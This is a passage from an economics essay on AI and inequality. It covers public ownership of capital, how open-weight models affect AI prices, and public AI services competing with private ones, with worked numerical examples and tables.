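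A 100% capital tax would give everyone the same income as equal ownership of all capital. Growiec and colleagues still prefer shared ownership, because capital's legal owners have strong reasons to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for a smaller basic income. Permits are harder to evade than a tax, because companies pay before they build. A land tax is even harder to evade, but natural resources account for at most about 5% of income, according to Trammell and Patel, so a tax on them could raise no more than that.

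Consumption taxes have more support among economists than the table might suggest. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) divide the AI transition into two stages. In the first, people remain the main consumers, and a constant tax on consumption can raise money without discouraging investment. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, so the tax would work less well and the government would have to tax capital directly.

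Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive and global tax on capital, though they accept that it would slow growth. Albrecht thinks it would hurt the people it is supposed to help. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return before tax has risen enough to provide it. The remaining workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. The easier it is to replace workers, the more firms cut back on machines. His argument matters most during a transition, while people still live mainly on wages. Once most households depend on payments from capital, they could lose some wages and still be better off overall.

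### A benchmark for public ownership

Suppose AI has raised capital's share of national income to 70%, and the richest tenth of people earn 30% of wages and own 90% of capital. They would receive 9% of national income as wages (30% of 30%) and 63% from capital (90% of 70%), or 72% altogether.

Now let the public own a fraction s of all capital and pay its income out equally to everyone. The private capital income of the richest tenth falls to 63% × (1 − s). They also get a tenth of the public payments, which comes to 7% × s. Their total share is therefore:

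9% + 63% × (1 − s) + 7% × s = 72% − 56% × s

The richest tenth receive 72% of income if all capital is privately owned, 69.2% if the public owns a twentieth of it (s = 0.05), 44% if the public owns half, and 16% if the public owns all of it. The next table repeats the calculation for other capital shares.

| Public share of all capital | Capital earns 40% of income | Capital earns 70% | Capital earns 100% |
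|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 72% | 90% |
| 5% | 52.4% | 69.2% | 86% |
| 10% | 50.8% | 66.4% | 82% |
| 50% | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 100% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

Small public stakes do little to limit inequality. If capital's share of income rose from 40% to 70%, the public would have to own about 32% of all capital just to keep the richest tenth's share of income at its initial 54%.

A public stake can look larger than it is if you consider only AI companies. Suppose the public owned half of every AI company, and those companies earned a fifth of all capital income. The public's share of capital income, s, would then be 0.1, and the richest tenth would still receive 66.4%. The effect would be even smaller if nearly all the income went to hardware and the public's half covered only software developers.

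The 70% capital share is an assumption, and it implies a more automated economy than most near-term forecasts do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by Anthropic, starts with labour earning 60% of American income. According to The State of AI, labour's share falls to 45.2% in the paper's extreme scenario for 2030, which leaves 54.8% for capital. Total output is about a third higher than it would be without AI, and total wages hardly change. A 70% capital share would require a longer or more drastic transition, though it lies in the middle of the range that Albrecht considers possible.

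The richest tenth own roughly 90% of American stocks, but a smaller share of all capital, which includes houses. If they owned 70% of all capital, their income share would start at 58% and fall by 0.42 points, instead of 0.56, for each percentage point of capital the public acquired. The calculation also assumes that the same people earn the highest wages and own the most capital.

The formula gives a straight line because it holds prices, output and behaviour constant, so each percentage point of public ownership moves the same amount of income. It also leaves out the cost of acquiring the public stake. A government that bought shares at the market price would have to borrow or give up other spending, and the sellers would still have the money from the sale.

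The other nine-tenths of people receive 28% of income when the public owns nothing and 56% when it owns half, so they gain from public ownership unless it makes the economy less than half as large. A one-off loss of that size seems unlikely. Slower growth is a bigger danger because it compounds. If public ownership cut annual growth from 10% to 8%, then after about 38 years the economy would be half the size it would otherwise have been. The economist Tom Holden, quoted on Marginal Revolution, argues that capital taxes would slow growth permanently in an economy that ran almost entirely on capital, whereas today they only lower the level of output. A public fund that paid out all its income could have a similar effect, because private owners would have reinvested some of that money.

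Prices could also bend the line. A public owner might charge less than a private one, so customers would gain and the fund would have less to pay out. Open-weight models don't appear in the formula because a free copy pays no dividend. They can change the richest tenth's share only by changing what companies can charge, and therefore how much income capital earns.

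## What do freely released models do to prices and profits?

An open-weight model limits what a closed competitor can charge, because any company with suitable chips can download the open model and sell access to it. These companies all sell the same model and paid nothing to train it, so competition should push their prices toward the cost of running it.

Suppose an open model and a closed model each cost $2 per unit of use to run, and the closed model sells for $10. Users think the closed model's better quality is worth an extra $3 per unit. Once hosts offer the open model at $2, users will pay at most $5 for the closed one. If its developer cuts the price to $5 to keep them, its margin falls from $8 to $3 per unit, and users save $5.

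If the two models cost the same to run, the closed model's margin can't exceed the value users place on its quality lead. If the open model improved until users valued that lead at $1, the closed model's price could be at most $3, leaving $1 toward training the next model. A lead of a few months, like the one closed models had in late 2025, can therefore be worth a lot of money.

### Why a closed price may stay high

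The $5 ceiling assumes that everyone values quality equally. Suppose instead that 100 users each buy one unit, and that 60 of them value the closed model's lead at $3 and 40 value it at $8. The developer can cut its price to $5 and keep everyone, or hold it at $10 and keep only the 40.

| | Before the open release | Price cut to $5 | Price held at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the closed model | 100 | 100 | 40 |
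| Developer's margin per user | $8 | $3 | $8 |
| Developer's total margin | $800 | $300 | $320 |
| Users' total gain from the open release | n/a | $500 | $300 |

The developer loses most of its customers but still makes slightly more profit by holding its price than by cutting it. The 60 customers who leave each save $8 but give up quality they value at $3. This wastes $180 in total, because the closed model would cost no more to run for them than the open one.

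A developer can do better still by selling a cheaper, weaker model to the 60, as long as the other 40 keep buying the expensive one. OpenAI's prices in the summer of 2026 fit this pattern. In June it launched GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price as its predecessor, $5 per million input tokens (a token is a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word). A month later it cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to $0.20. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), without the cut Luna would have compared badly with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on cost per task.

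OpenAI and Anthropic also put pressure on each other's prices, and would do so even if nobody published model weights. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other in September 2026.

### The record on prices

The best price data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on an index of standard tests. The number of suppliers on the marketplace grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new hosts joined to serve open models. But hosts don't all sell at cost. Prices for the same open model varied widely between them, and differences in speed explained only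 part of the variation.

Weighted by use, the prices of closed models changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. Closed developers usually kept a model's launch price for its whole life and then introduced a better model at a similar price. The list prices of flagship models therefore don't show much of the competition. The price of the cheapest model that could match the original GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years.

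*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares the prices of cheap and expensive models using 62 launch prices and price changes from 2020 to 2026. The price of the cheapest class halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no steady decline. The method partly produces this contrast, because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model that dropped below $5 would leave the class rather than lower its average.

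Du also found that the trend in prices changed in May 2024, which he attributes to competition. DeepSeek released its open-weight V2 model that month at $0.14 per million tokens, but OpenAI also launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so the change in trend can't separate the effects of the two releases. More persuasive evidence comes from early 2025, when DeepSeek sold its R1 reasoning model for $0.55 and OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Unless DeepSeek was selling far below cost, most of OpenAI's price was margin.

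### How much people use open models

Open models held a minority of the market in 2025 despite low prices and test scores close to those of closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines daily OpenRouter data from May to September 2025 with results from four benchmarks. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, but they accounted for 21% of tokens and 4% of revenue on OpenRouter. In a regression that controlled for price and test scores, open models were used 63–88% less than comparable closed models.

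Nagle and Yue then estimated what this reluctance cost. For each closed model, they looked for an open one that was both cheaper and better on a given benchmark, and calculated the saving if all the closed model's users switched. Spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. Scaling this up to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. They estimated that open models were already saving their users between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

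The $24.8 billion figure overstates waste. Buyers may have good reasons to pay for reliability, customer support or privacy, which benchmarks don't measure, and OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market. The lower figure probably understates the benefit of open models, because it compares what their users pay with existing closed-model prices and so leaves out any reduction in those prices that open models had already caused. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold down closed-model prices, but their data cannot prove it.

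The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI developers. According to its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, though they accounted for less than 4% of spending. During June, the average price customers paid per token for closed frontier models rose about 12%. Some of the increase may reflect a shift toward more expensive models, but it is hard to reconcile with open models simply capping the price of closed ones. It fits the case in which a closed developer gives up the customers who care least about quality.

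In July the average price per token on the gateway fell by 13.6%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes the whole decline to customers choosing cheaper models, since the average would have been flat if they had kept June's mix. OpenAI cut Luna's price on 30 July, too late to make much difference. Anthropic received 65% of spending for 30% of tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other providers. Customers can switch models on the gateway by changing one line of code, so the trouble of switching can't easily explain this premium on its own.

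Open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July to 8.6%, almost entirely because of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. By 22 August, they accounted for 62% of the gateway's tokens, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported a share of 69% on OpenRouter, more than three times what Nagle and Yue had found a year earlier.

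These shares could fall again. Demirer and colleagues saw open models lose ground in late 2025, after xAI released a cheap closed model for programmers. Both platforms attract developers who like to compare models, and their data exclude companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic. Open models also look more important when usage is measured in tokens rather than dollars. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter traffic, concludes that people use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for high-volume, lower-value ones.

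### Who receives the saving?

Most of the money saved goes first to businesses. Nagle and Yue note that the "consumers" in their estimates are often companies, and on Vercel's gateway in June, products sold to other businesses accounted for 60% of spending. The savings are largest for the heaviest users, including programmers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

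A business that saves money on AI can keep the savings as profit, or competition may force it to lower its own prices. Which of these happens matters for inequality because mostly the same people own shares in the businesses that use AI and the businesses that sell it. Suppose competition from freely released models takes $100 from AI developers' profits. If American households owned those developers in the same proportions as they own shares in general, the richest tenth would lose $87. If businesses that use AI kept $60 of the $100 and passed $40 on to customers, the richest tenth would get back $52 as shareholders and, assuming they did a quarter of all household spending, another $10 as customers. That would leave them $25 worse off. If businesses passed on the whole $100, the richest tenth would be $62 worse off.

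Chip owners may take another part. A host's $2 cost is mostly the price of computing time, which can rise if cheap models attract more use than existing chips can handle. Suppose the host's cost rises to $3. The open model then sells for $3 and the closed one for at most $6. The closed developer's margin is still $3, but users save $4 instead of $5, and the chip owners get the other dollar.

How often this happens depends on how strongly use responds to price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host cuts its price for a model by 10%, use of that host's version rises by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Some of that increase comes from other hosts, so total use probably rises by less. On this evidence, price cuts alone would not cause a rush for chips. But demand is also growing for other reasons, and the number of tokens passing through Vercel's gateway rose 59% in July.

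Over a longer period, open models could shift much of income toward hardware owners. In the earlier example of an economy run by machines and instructions, competition among AI suppliers raised hardware owners' share of income and lowered the shares going to software and wages. Publishing a model's weights creates that kind of competition, so income could become more unequal than under a software monopoly if few people owned the hardware.

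Free access is also a poor substitute for income. A household that spends $20 a month on AI can't save more than $20 a month when the price drops to zero, while a dividend has no such limit. People can sell what they make with a free model, but because everyone else can too, competition will push the price toward the cost of running the model. To earn more than that, a seller needs something others can't download, such as a trusted name, unusual data or a data center. An open release is therefore most valuable to people who already have another source of income.

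### When does a developer choose to be open?

Economists first studied this kind of competition in software. In 2006, Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Pankaj Ghemawat modelled competition between Microsoft's Windows and the free operating system Linux. Each system becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so Microsoft has a reason to charge less than it could to keep adding users. With a large enough head start, Windows can survive indefinitely against a free competitor.

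In the same year, Nicholas Economides and Evangelos Katsamakas added the companies that write applications. They found that a proprietary system was likely to dominate an open one, but that application makers on an open platform could earn more than a whole industry built on a proprietary platform. Profit may therefore move to the application makers instead of disappearing.

In both models, one system is open and the other is closed from the start. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead let a developer choose how open to be. In the first period, an established developer sets its fee and its level of openness, and a company that adapts AI models into a product (such as the coding tool Cursor) decides how much to invest in quality. In the second period, the product company may switch to a newly arrived developer.

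Openness helps the established developer at first, because it makes the model easier to adapt and so increases use. But published tools and technical details also make it easier to adapt the newcomer's model. Experience has the opposite effect, since much of what the product company learns about one model is useless with another. If Q is the product's quality in the first period (which also determines how much people use it), k is the strength of learning and η is the first-period level of openness, the product company stays only if:

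kQ ≥ η

The left side is the benefit of experience with the old model, and the right side is the help that openness gives to the new one. The established developer has three possible strategies:

- **Harvest:** when learning is weak, the product company will leave anyway, so the developer opens fully and charges a high fee while it can.
- **Defend:** when learning is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness, to make leaving harder.
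- **Dominate:** when learning is stronger still, the developer charges a low fee to encourage use. The experience this creates is enough to hold the product company even with a fairly open model.

Xu and colleagues then ask what happens if a government requires full openness. The table shows the results of their formulas for the values in one of their illustrations, where openness can range from 0 to 1.5 and the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5. Welfare is all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users, in arbitrary units.

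| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Welfare | Welfare if openness is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 56 | 154 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 145 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 159 | 154 |

The last row shows what Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". Compulsory openness makes the newcomer so attractive that the established developer stops trying to keep its customer and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The product company then invests less in the first period, and this loss outweighs the later gain from a better alternative.

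With these values, the trap is small. It appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, where the model's range ends, and in the last row it reduces welfare by 3%. In the Defend row, compulsory openness nearly triples welfare, although restricting openness had raised the established developer's profit by only about 1%. These effects would differ in size with other values, but judging by this model alone, a government would have more reason to worry about a defensive developer than about the trap. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if experience with one model is useful with another.

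The trap also depends on the assumption that only the established developer sells access to its model. If full openness meant publishing the weights, other companies could host the same model and sell access at cost, and the developer could not raise its fee. More importantly, the analysis leaves out the cost of training, because it treats the quality of both underlying models as fixed in advance. A developer that expected to lose its margin might train a weaker model or none at all, so these results are not enough to judge whether compulsory openness would be wise.

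### Do open models need public support?

*If open source is to win, it must go public* disputes the claim, often made by supporters of open models, that free weights will spread the gains from AI without further help. Running a large model takes expensive chips and skilled staff, and the additional training and software that turn weights into a useful assistant often remain private. Licences can change, and the data from people's use of open models, which would help to improve them, is scattered among many separate operators. The paper therefore calls for public money to run and improve open models as well as to train them.

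Private hosts already provide access to freely released models. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, and customers needed neither chips nor specialist staff to use it. MIT Sloan's summary of their study compares such hosts to Red Hat, which built a business on supporting Linux for companies that did not want to maintain it themselves. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that commercial hosting may not last. That concern seems weak when applied to any one host, since another can offer the same weights. Commercial prices are well under a dollar per million tokens, so most businesses don't need a public host. The case for public computing is stronger for researchers who need to examine or alter a model's internal workings, and for people who can't afford even a low price.

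The argument is stronger for the supply of new models, because hosts keep old models cheap but don't train new ones. Private companies trained all the most popular open models. In May 2025, people downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1-8B about 6 million times a month from the main public repository, compared with 900,000 for the nonprofit EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2-7B. Meta released its Llama weights through 2025 but kept those of its Muse Spark model private in 2026.

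*If open source is to win, it must go public* also considers the objection that regulation would work better, and replies that rules can restrain companies but can't guarantee anyone access. It answers the objection that public projects tend to be slow, inefficient and open to capture by private interests by pointing out that public institutions produced GPS and the internet. Those examples show that public technology can succeed, but not how often it does.

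Public subsidies for AI could benefit companies rather than the public. The paper concedes that if governments paid for running open models, companies such as Meta and the makers of applications would benefit. A general subsidy for AI use could even leave product companies worse off. In one range of Xu and colleagues' model, a subsidy leads the established developer to abandon its low-fee strategy. In one of their illustrations, the fee rises from 0.8 to 2.5, so a product company with a subsidy of 0.5 pays 2.0 instead of 0.8. A subsidy limited to open models would be harder for a closed developer to capture. In the example at the start, paying hosts $1 per unit would lower the open price to $1 and the most a closed developer could charge to $4. If chips were scarce, though, their owners could capture much of the subsidy by raising the price of computing time.

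In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes a different use of the money. He wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a "research commons" that gives independent scientists enough compute to work on frontier models. He accepts that it would not match the budgets of the largest private developers, but it might not need to in order to lower prices. If the commons published a model that reduced the closed developer's quality lead from $3 to $2, the closed developer could charge no more than $4, and people who never used the public model would save a dollar on every unit they bought.

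## What happens when a public AI service competes with private ones?

A public body that publishes a model leaves companies to host it. It could also run the model on machines it operates and offer an AI service directly to the public. This service might hold down private prices, but it can serve only as many people as its machines allow, and private companies can change their prices in response.

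### The case for a public option

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares a public option for AI to the postal service. The government would pay for general-purpose models and offer them to everyone. Private companies could continue, but they would have to match the public service's price and quality to keep their customers. An accountable agency would also openly make some decisions that companies now make in private, such as who gets access when demand exceeds computing capacity.

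*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal 2024, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator) argues that the American government should own data centres, train models on them and hire its own AI staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect this to lower prices because a public service has no shareholders to pay, and because a government that can do the work itself can turn down a bad offer from a contractor. The second reason holds even if ordinary people never use the public service. They consider existing American programmes too small and too dependent on private companies. The National AI Research Resource, for example, is a pilot that gives researchers computing time, but AI companies contribute much of what it hands out.

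Sieker and colleagues more modestly ask for at least one fully open-source model close to the frontier, with enough public computing and skilled staff to support it. They do not want governments to copy every layer of the private industry.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) go much further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They propose that, if investors lose faith in the two companies, the government should turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their computing like a water or electricity utility. Judging by Anthropic's stock-market debut three months after the proposal was published in August 2026, their condition is far from being met.

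Governments also use the term "public AI" for arrangements that don't provide a public alternative. A later study of nine countries by Sitaraman and Karun Parek finds four approaches, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*. One is a public option, and another is to pay outside suppliers to provide the service.

### Can a government match private scale?

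Drawing on experience in government supercomputing and the AI industry, Lockwood (2024) replies to Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI* that staffing is the main obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for an affordable workforce that cares about the mission, but Lockwood argues that people who can build frontier models are too expensive, and that many would leave for better pay once the government had trained them. To compete, the government would have to pay some of them more than the president earns. Schneier and Sanders would instead bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objects go elsewhere, which many would do if Lockwood is right about the job market.

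Most of the money for a public AI service would go on duplicating data centres that private companies have already built. Lockwood calls it "not tractable, full stop" for the government to compete directly with the largest AI companies on frontier models. A public data centre could also sit idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. Lockwood prefers the existing partnerships, in which American science agencies pay contractors to build and run national supercomputers.

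Sitaraman and Pascal answer that public AI would complement private AI, and that the government has managed hard technical projects before, including the Apollo programme and the internet. Lockwood objects that those projects had no commercial rival, whereas AI is already part of profitable products. Sitaraman and Pascal also cite Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme, which did involve a commercial product. But the government mostly paid private companies to develop and make the vaccines, which is closer to what Lockwood recommends.

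Lockwood's argument is convincing against a public laboratory that tries to lead the field, but weaker against a public service that runs open-weight models, since somebody else has already paid to train them. The service would still need a lot of hardware. A public programme that spent a tenth of what Anthropic has contracted to spend in the year after September 2026 would cost about $7 billion a year, far more than the five national programmes described earlier put together. Any public service that opens soon will therefore probably be small compared with demand.

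### A free service with too few places

A small public service can raise private prices. Mekonnen (2026), in *Luck Out or Outpay?*, shows this with a model of a private monopolist competing with a free service of limited capacity. Mekonnen's examples are housing, education and healthcare, not AI.

A quarter of buyers value the good at $1, half value it at $4 and a quarter at $11. Each wants one unit, and the monopolist can supply any number at no cost. Without a competitor, it charges $4, sells to three-quarters of the buyers and earns an average of $3 per buyer in the whole market. (A price of $1 would earn $1, and a price of $11 would earn $2.75.) The $11 buyers each get $7 of consumer surplus, the difference between what the good is worth to them and what they pay. The other buyers get none, so the average over all buyers is $1.75.

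The government then opens a free service with places for a quarter of buyers, hoping to help the $1 group. If nobody else changed their behaviour, average consumer surplus would rise to $2. But the $4 buyers have been paying as much as the good is worth to them, so they would rather try for a free place. If more people apply than there are places, the service holds a lottery.

The monopolist earns more by selling only to the $11 buyers. The other three-quarters of buyers then compete for public places that can serve a quarter of all buyers, so each applicant has a one-in-three chance. That chance is worth 11/3 to an $11 buyer, who will therefore pay up to 11 − 11/3 = 22/3, or $7.33, for a guaranteed unit. The monopolist charges that price and makes a profit of 11/6, or $1.83. If it also sold to $4 buyers, its best price would be $2, half of all buyers would buy, and its profit would be $1.

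The table compares this result with the monopolist alone and with the free service alone, where everybody has a one-in-four chance. Consumer surplus and profit are averages over all buyers.

| | Monopolist alone | Both | Free service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private price | $4.00 | $7.33 | n/a |
| Buyers who get the good | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Surplus of each $1 buyer | $0 | $0.33 | $0.25 |
| Surplus of each $4 buyer | $0 | $1.33 | $1.00 |
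| Surplus of each $11 buyer | $7.00 | $3.67 | $2.75 |
| Average consumer surplus | $1.75 | $1.67 | $1.25 |
| Average profit | $3.00 | $1.83 | $0 |

Adding a free public service nearly doubles the private monopolist's price. It also reduces the number of people who get the good, because the monopolist drops twice as many customers as the free service can take. The monopolist accepts lower sales because crowding in the public service makes the guaranteed access it sells more valuable.

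Consumers as a group lose slightly, but their gains are much more equal. Everyone's expected gain is a third of their valuation, because lottery applicants have a one-in-three chance of winning and the monopolist's price leaves the $11 buyers no better off than the lottery would. The $11 buyers receive 55% of all consumer surplus, compared with 100% under the monopolist alone. Their share would also be 55% if the free service operated alone, so by this measure the mixture is exactly as equal as the public regime. The $1 and $4 buyers are better off in the mixture than in either unmixed regime.

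The answer changes if we count profit as well as surplus. If the $11 buyers own the monopolist, they get 100% of the combined surplus and profit under the monopolist alone, 79% in the mixture and 55% under the free service alone. Inequality in the mixture then falls between the other two cases, even though the price does not.

These are shares of the gain from one good, so we can infer little from them about income inequality. People's willingness to pay also depends partly on what they can afford. Mekonnen leaves out the cost of the free service, which taxpayers would have to cover.

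### How much capacity is enough?

The same three groups of buyers can be used to work out what happens at other capacities.

| Free places, as a share of buyers | Private price | Chance of a free place | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | n/a | $1.75 |
| 2% | $3.68 | 8% | $2.01 |
| 5% | $10.27 | 7% | $0.33 |
| 25% | $7.33 | 33% | $1.67 |
| 50% | $3.67 | 67% | $3.33 |

With public capacity at 2%, the monopolist cuts its price a little to keep the $4 buyers. Once capacity passes 3%, it stops serving them and the price jumps above $10. Consumers as a group remain worse off until capacity reaches about 26%, so in this example a small public service does far more damage than a medium-sized one. The price stays above $4 until capacity reaches about 48%.

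The jump occurs because the buyers fall into three separate clumps. Mekonnen's general results assume that valuations vary smoothly. Let k be the free capacity as a share of all buyers, and F(θ) the share of buyers who value the good at less than θ. If the monopolist sells to everyone above a cutoff θ, the chance of a free place is k/F(θ), and the highest price it can charge is:

p = θ × (1 − k/F(θ))

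When the free service expands (k rises), the monopolist always raises the cutoff θ, which sends more people to the free service. Mekonnen proves that the chance of getting a free place still improves, so people who rely on the free service gain from every expansion. People who keep buying gain only if the price falls. Better odds in the lottery push the price down, but a higher cutoff pushes it up because the remaining customers are willing to pay more.

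Every expansion helps everyone if the first effect is always the larger one. Let ω(θ) be the chance of getting a free place that would make θ the monopolist's most profitable cutoff. The condition holds exactly when θ(1 − ω(θ)) never rises as θ increases above the ordinary monopoly price. This requires the monopolist to lose customers quickly enough as it raises its cutoff, or the revenue it gives up on each excluded customer to grow quickly enough.

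Valuations spread evenly between $0 and $1 meet the condition, and the private service's price is then (1 − k)/2. A free service for a fifth of buyers (k = 0.2) lowers that price from 50 cents to 40 cents and raises average consumer surplus from 12.5 cents to 22 cents. The free service alone would produce only 10 cents, so consumers do much better with both services than with either one alone.

The condition fails if 95% of buyers value the good at more than 50 cents and only 5% value it at less. Hardly anyone is priced out before the free service arrives, so it has few people to help. Even so, consumers as a group do better than under the monopolist alone once the free service's capacity passes about 7% of the market. They are worst off when capacity is about 1.2%. The total of consumer surplus and profit keeps falling until capacity reaches about 24%, because the lottery gives some places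 to people who value them little.

The danger to consumers is therefore greatest when the public service is small, most people can already afford the private one, and customers fall into distinct groups. AI customers might well fall into such groups, since a software company and a household get very different value from the same model.

### Why competition weakens the effect

Competition between private companies reduces their incentive to crowd the public service. A company that turns away a customer loses the whole sale but shares the benefit of a more crowded public service with all its competitors. In Mekonnen's version with several identical companies, the incentive shrinks as their number grows and disappears in the limit. The price then falls to cost, and everyone who wants a free place gets one.

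With valuations spread evenly between $0 and $1 and N companies, Mekonnen's equation gives a price of (1 − k)/(N + 1). If the free service has places for a fifth of buyers, one company charges 40 cents, four charge 16 cents and nine charge 8 cents. The chance of a free place rises from 33% to 56% and then to 71%. But the public service lowers the price by less when there are more companies, by 10 cents with one and by 2 cents with nine.

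Several AI developers already compete on price, so a jump like the one in the example seems unlikely now. It would become more likely if one company pulled well ahead, or if owning stakes in competitors made Google and Microsoft less eager to take customers from them.

### Does the model fit AI?

Free or subsidised time on a public supercomputer resembles Mekonnen's public service fairly closely. The supply is fixed, and applicants who miss out must pay a cloud company or go without. But supercomputing centres usually allocate time on merit rather than by lottery, and a panel that chose well would waste fewer places.

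A more important difference is that people can use several AI services. Mekonnen also considers buyers who try the free service first and buy from the monopolist only if they don't get a place. The monopolist can then no longer affect how crowded the free service is, so it keeps charging the ordinary monopoly price. In the example with three groups and free places for a quarter of buyers, the price stays at $4 and average consumer surplus rises to $2.56.

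Most of that improvement goes to the people who already gained the most. Each $11 buyer now expects a surplus of $8, up from $3.67 when buyers had to choose one supplier. Each $1 buyer expects 25 cents instead of 33 cents, because the $11 buyers now compete for free places too. A public AI service could try to protect those places by turning away anyone who pays for a private one, but it would have trouble checking who does.

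The public-option model does not fit freely copied weights. If a public laboratory publishes an AI model's weights, private hosts can add machines to meet demand, so there is no fixed number of places for the closed developer to crowd. The standard model of a dominant company facing many small competitors, which Mekonnen contrasts with the public option, fits better. If those competitors can expand at a constant cost, the dominant company can't make their service worse, and their price limits what it can charge. If their costs rise as they expand, as they might when chips are scarce, the dominant company can still weaken them by pushing customers their way. A government may therefore lower private prices more by publishing a model's weights than by running a small free service, provided that hosts can obtain chips.

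Mekonnen's results also change if the public service charges a fee or has lower quality. When the service is only slightly worse or more expensive than in the basic model, the monopolist still gains by crowding it. When it is much less attractive but has plenty of capacity, the monopolist prefers to undercut it. Few people then use the public service, so it can look like a failure even though it lowers the private price.

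Private sellers can raise their prices when a public competitor enters the market. In Chile, private pharmacies did so after public ones opened nearby, according to *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024). The public pharmacies sold the same drugs at about a third of the price but with lower-quality service. People who switched to them gained, while those who stayed with private pharmacies lost. Atal and colleagues attribute the price rise to the market splitting, with public and private pharmacies serving different customers. A closed AI developer might also raise its prices in response to a cheap public service, even if that service never ran out of capacity.

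They also estimate that opening public pharmacies throughout Chile would reduce consumers' yearly spending on drugs by 1.6%, a small saving given how low the pharmacies' prices are.

### A public company that sells at cost

A public AI company could charge for its service and expand to meet demand. Economists have studied such companies since the 1960s in "mixed oligopolies", markets where a few large companies compete and at least one pursues something other than profit. The public company usually aims to maximise welfare (consumer surplus plus profits, as before).

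*Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024) gives a simple example where the public company is less efficient than its private competitor. Suppose nobody will pay more than $10, and each extra unit on the market lowers the price by $1. The private company produces at no cost, while the public one spends either $1 or $2 per unit. Each decides how much to produce, taking the other's output as given.

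| | Price | Consumer surplus | Private profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private company alone | $5 | $12.50 | $25 | $37.50 |
| Public company alone, cost $1 | $1 | $40.50 | $0 | $40.50 |
| Both, public cost $1 | $1 | $40.50 | $1 | $41.50 |
| Public company alone, cost $2 | $2 | $32 | $0 | $32 |
| Both, public cost $2 | $2 | $32 | $4 | $36 |

Total welfare is always higher with the mixture than with the public company alone, because the private company makes some of the units more cheaply. It is also higher than under the private monopoly as long as the public company's cost is below about $1.67. At a cost of $2, total welfare is lower than under the monopoly, but consumers receive $32 instead of $12.50. Welfare is usually defined so that a dollar of profit counts the same as a dollar saved by a customer, so it can be higher under the monopoly even when most people would be much better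 off without it.

The result would also change if the companies set prices instead of quantities. The private company could then charge just under $2 and serve everyone. Consumers would still get about $32, and the total would rise to $48. The public company would sell nothing, but it would keep the price down as long as it stood ready to supply.

A public company can reduce welfare even when it is as efficient as its competitors. De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, studied this case in an industry where each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. The public company expands until the price equals the cost of its last unit. This raises total output but leads the private companies to produce less, so the public company makes some expensive units that they could have made more cheaply.

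The extra output matters more than the wasted cost when there are few private companies, and less when there are many. For example, suppose each company's first unit costs almost nothing, and its cost per extra unit rises as fast as the price falls. The table shows total welfare as a percentage of what the government could achieve by running every company.

| Private competitors | Public company maximises welfare | Public company maximises profit |
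|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 97.2% |

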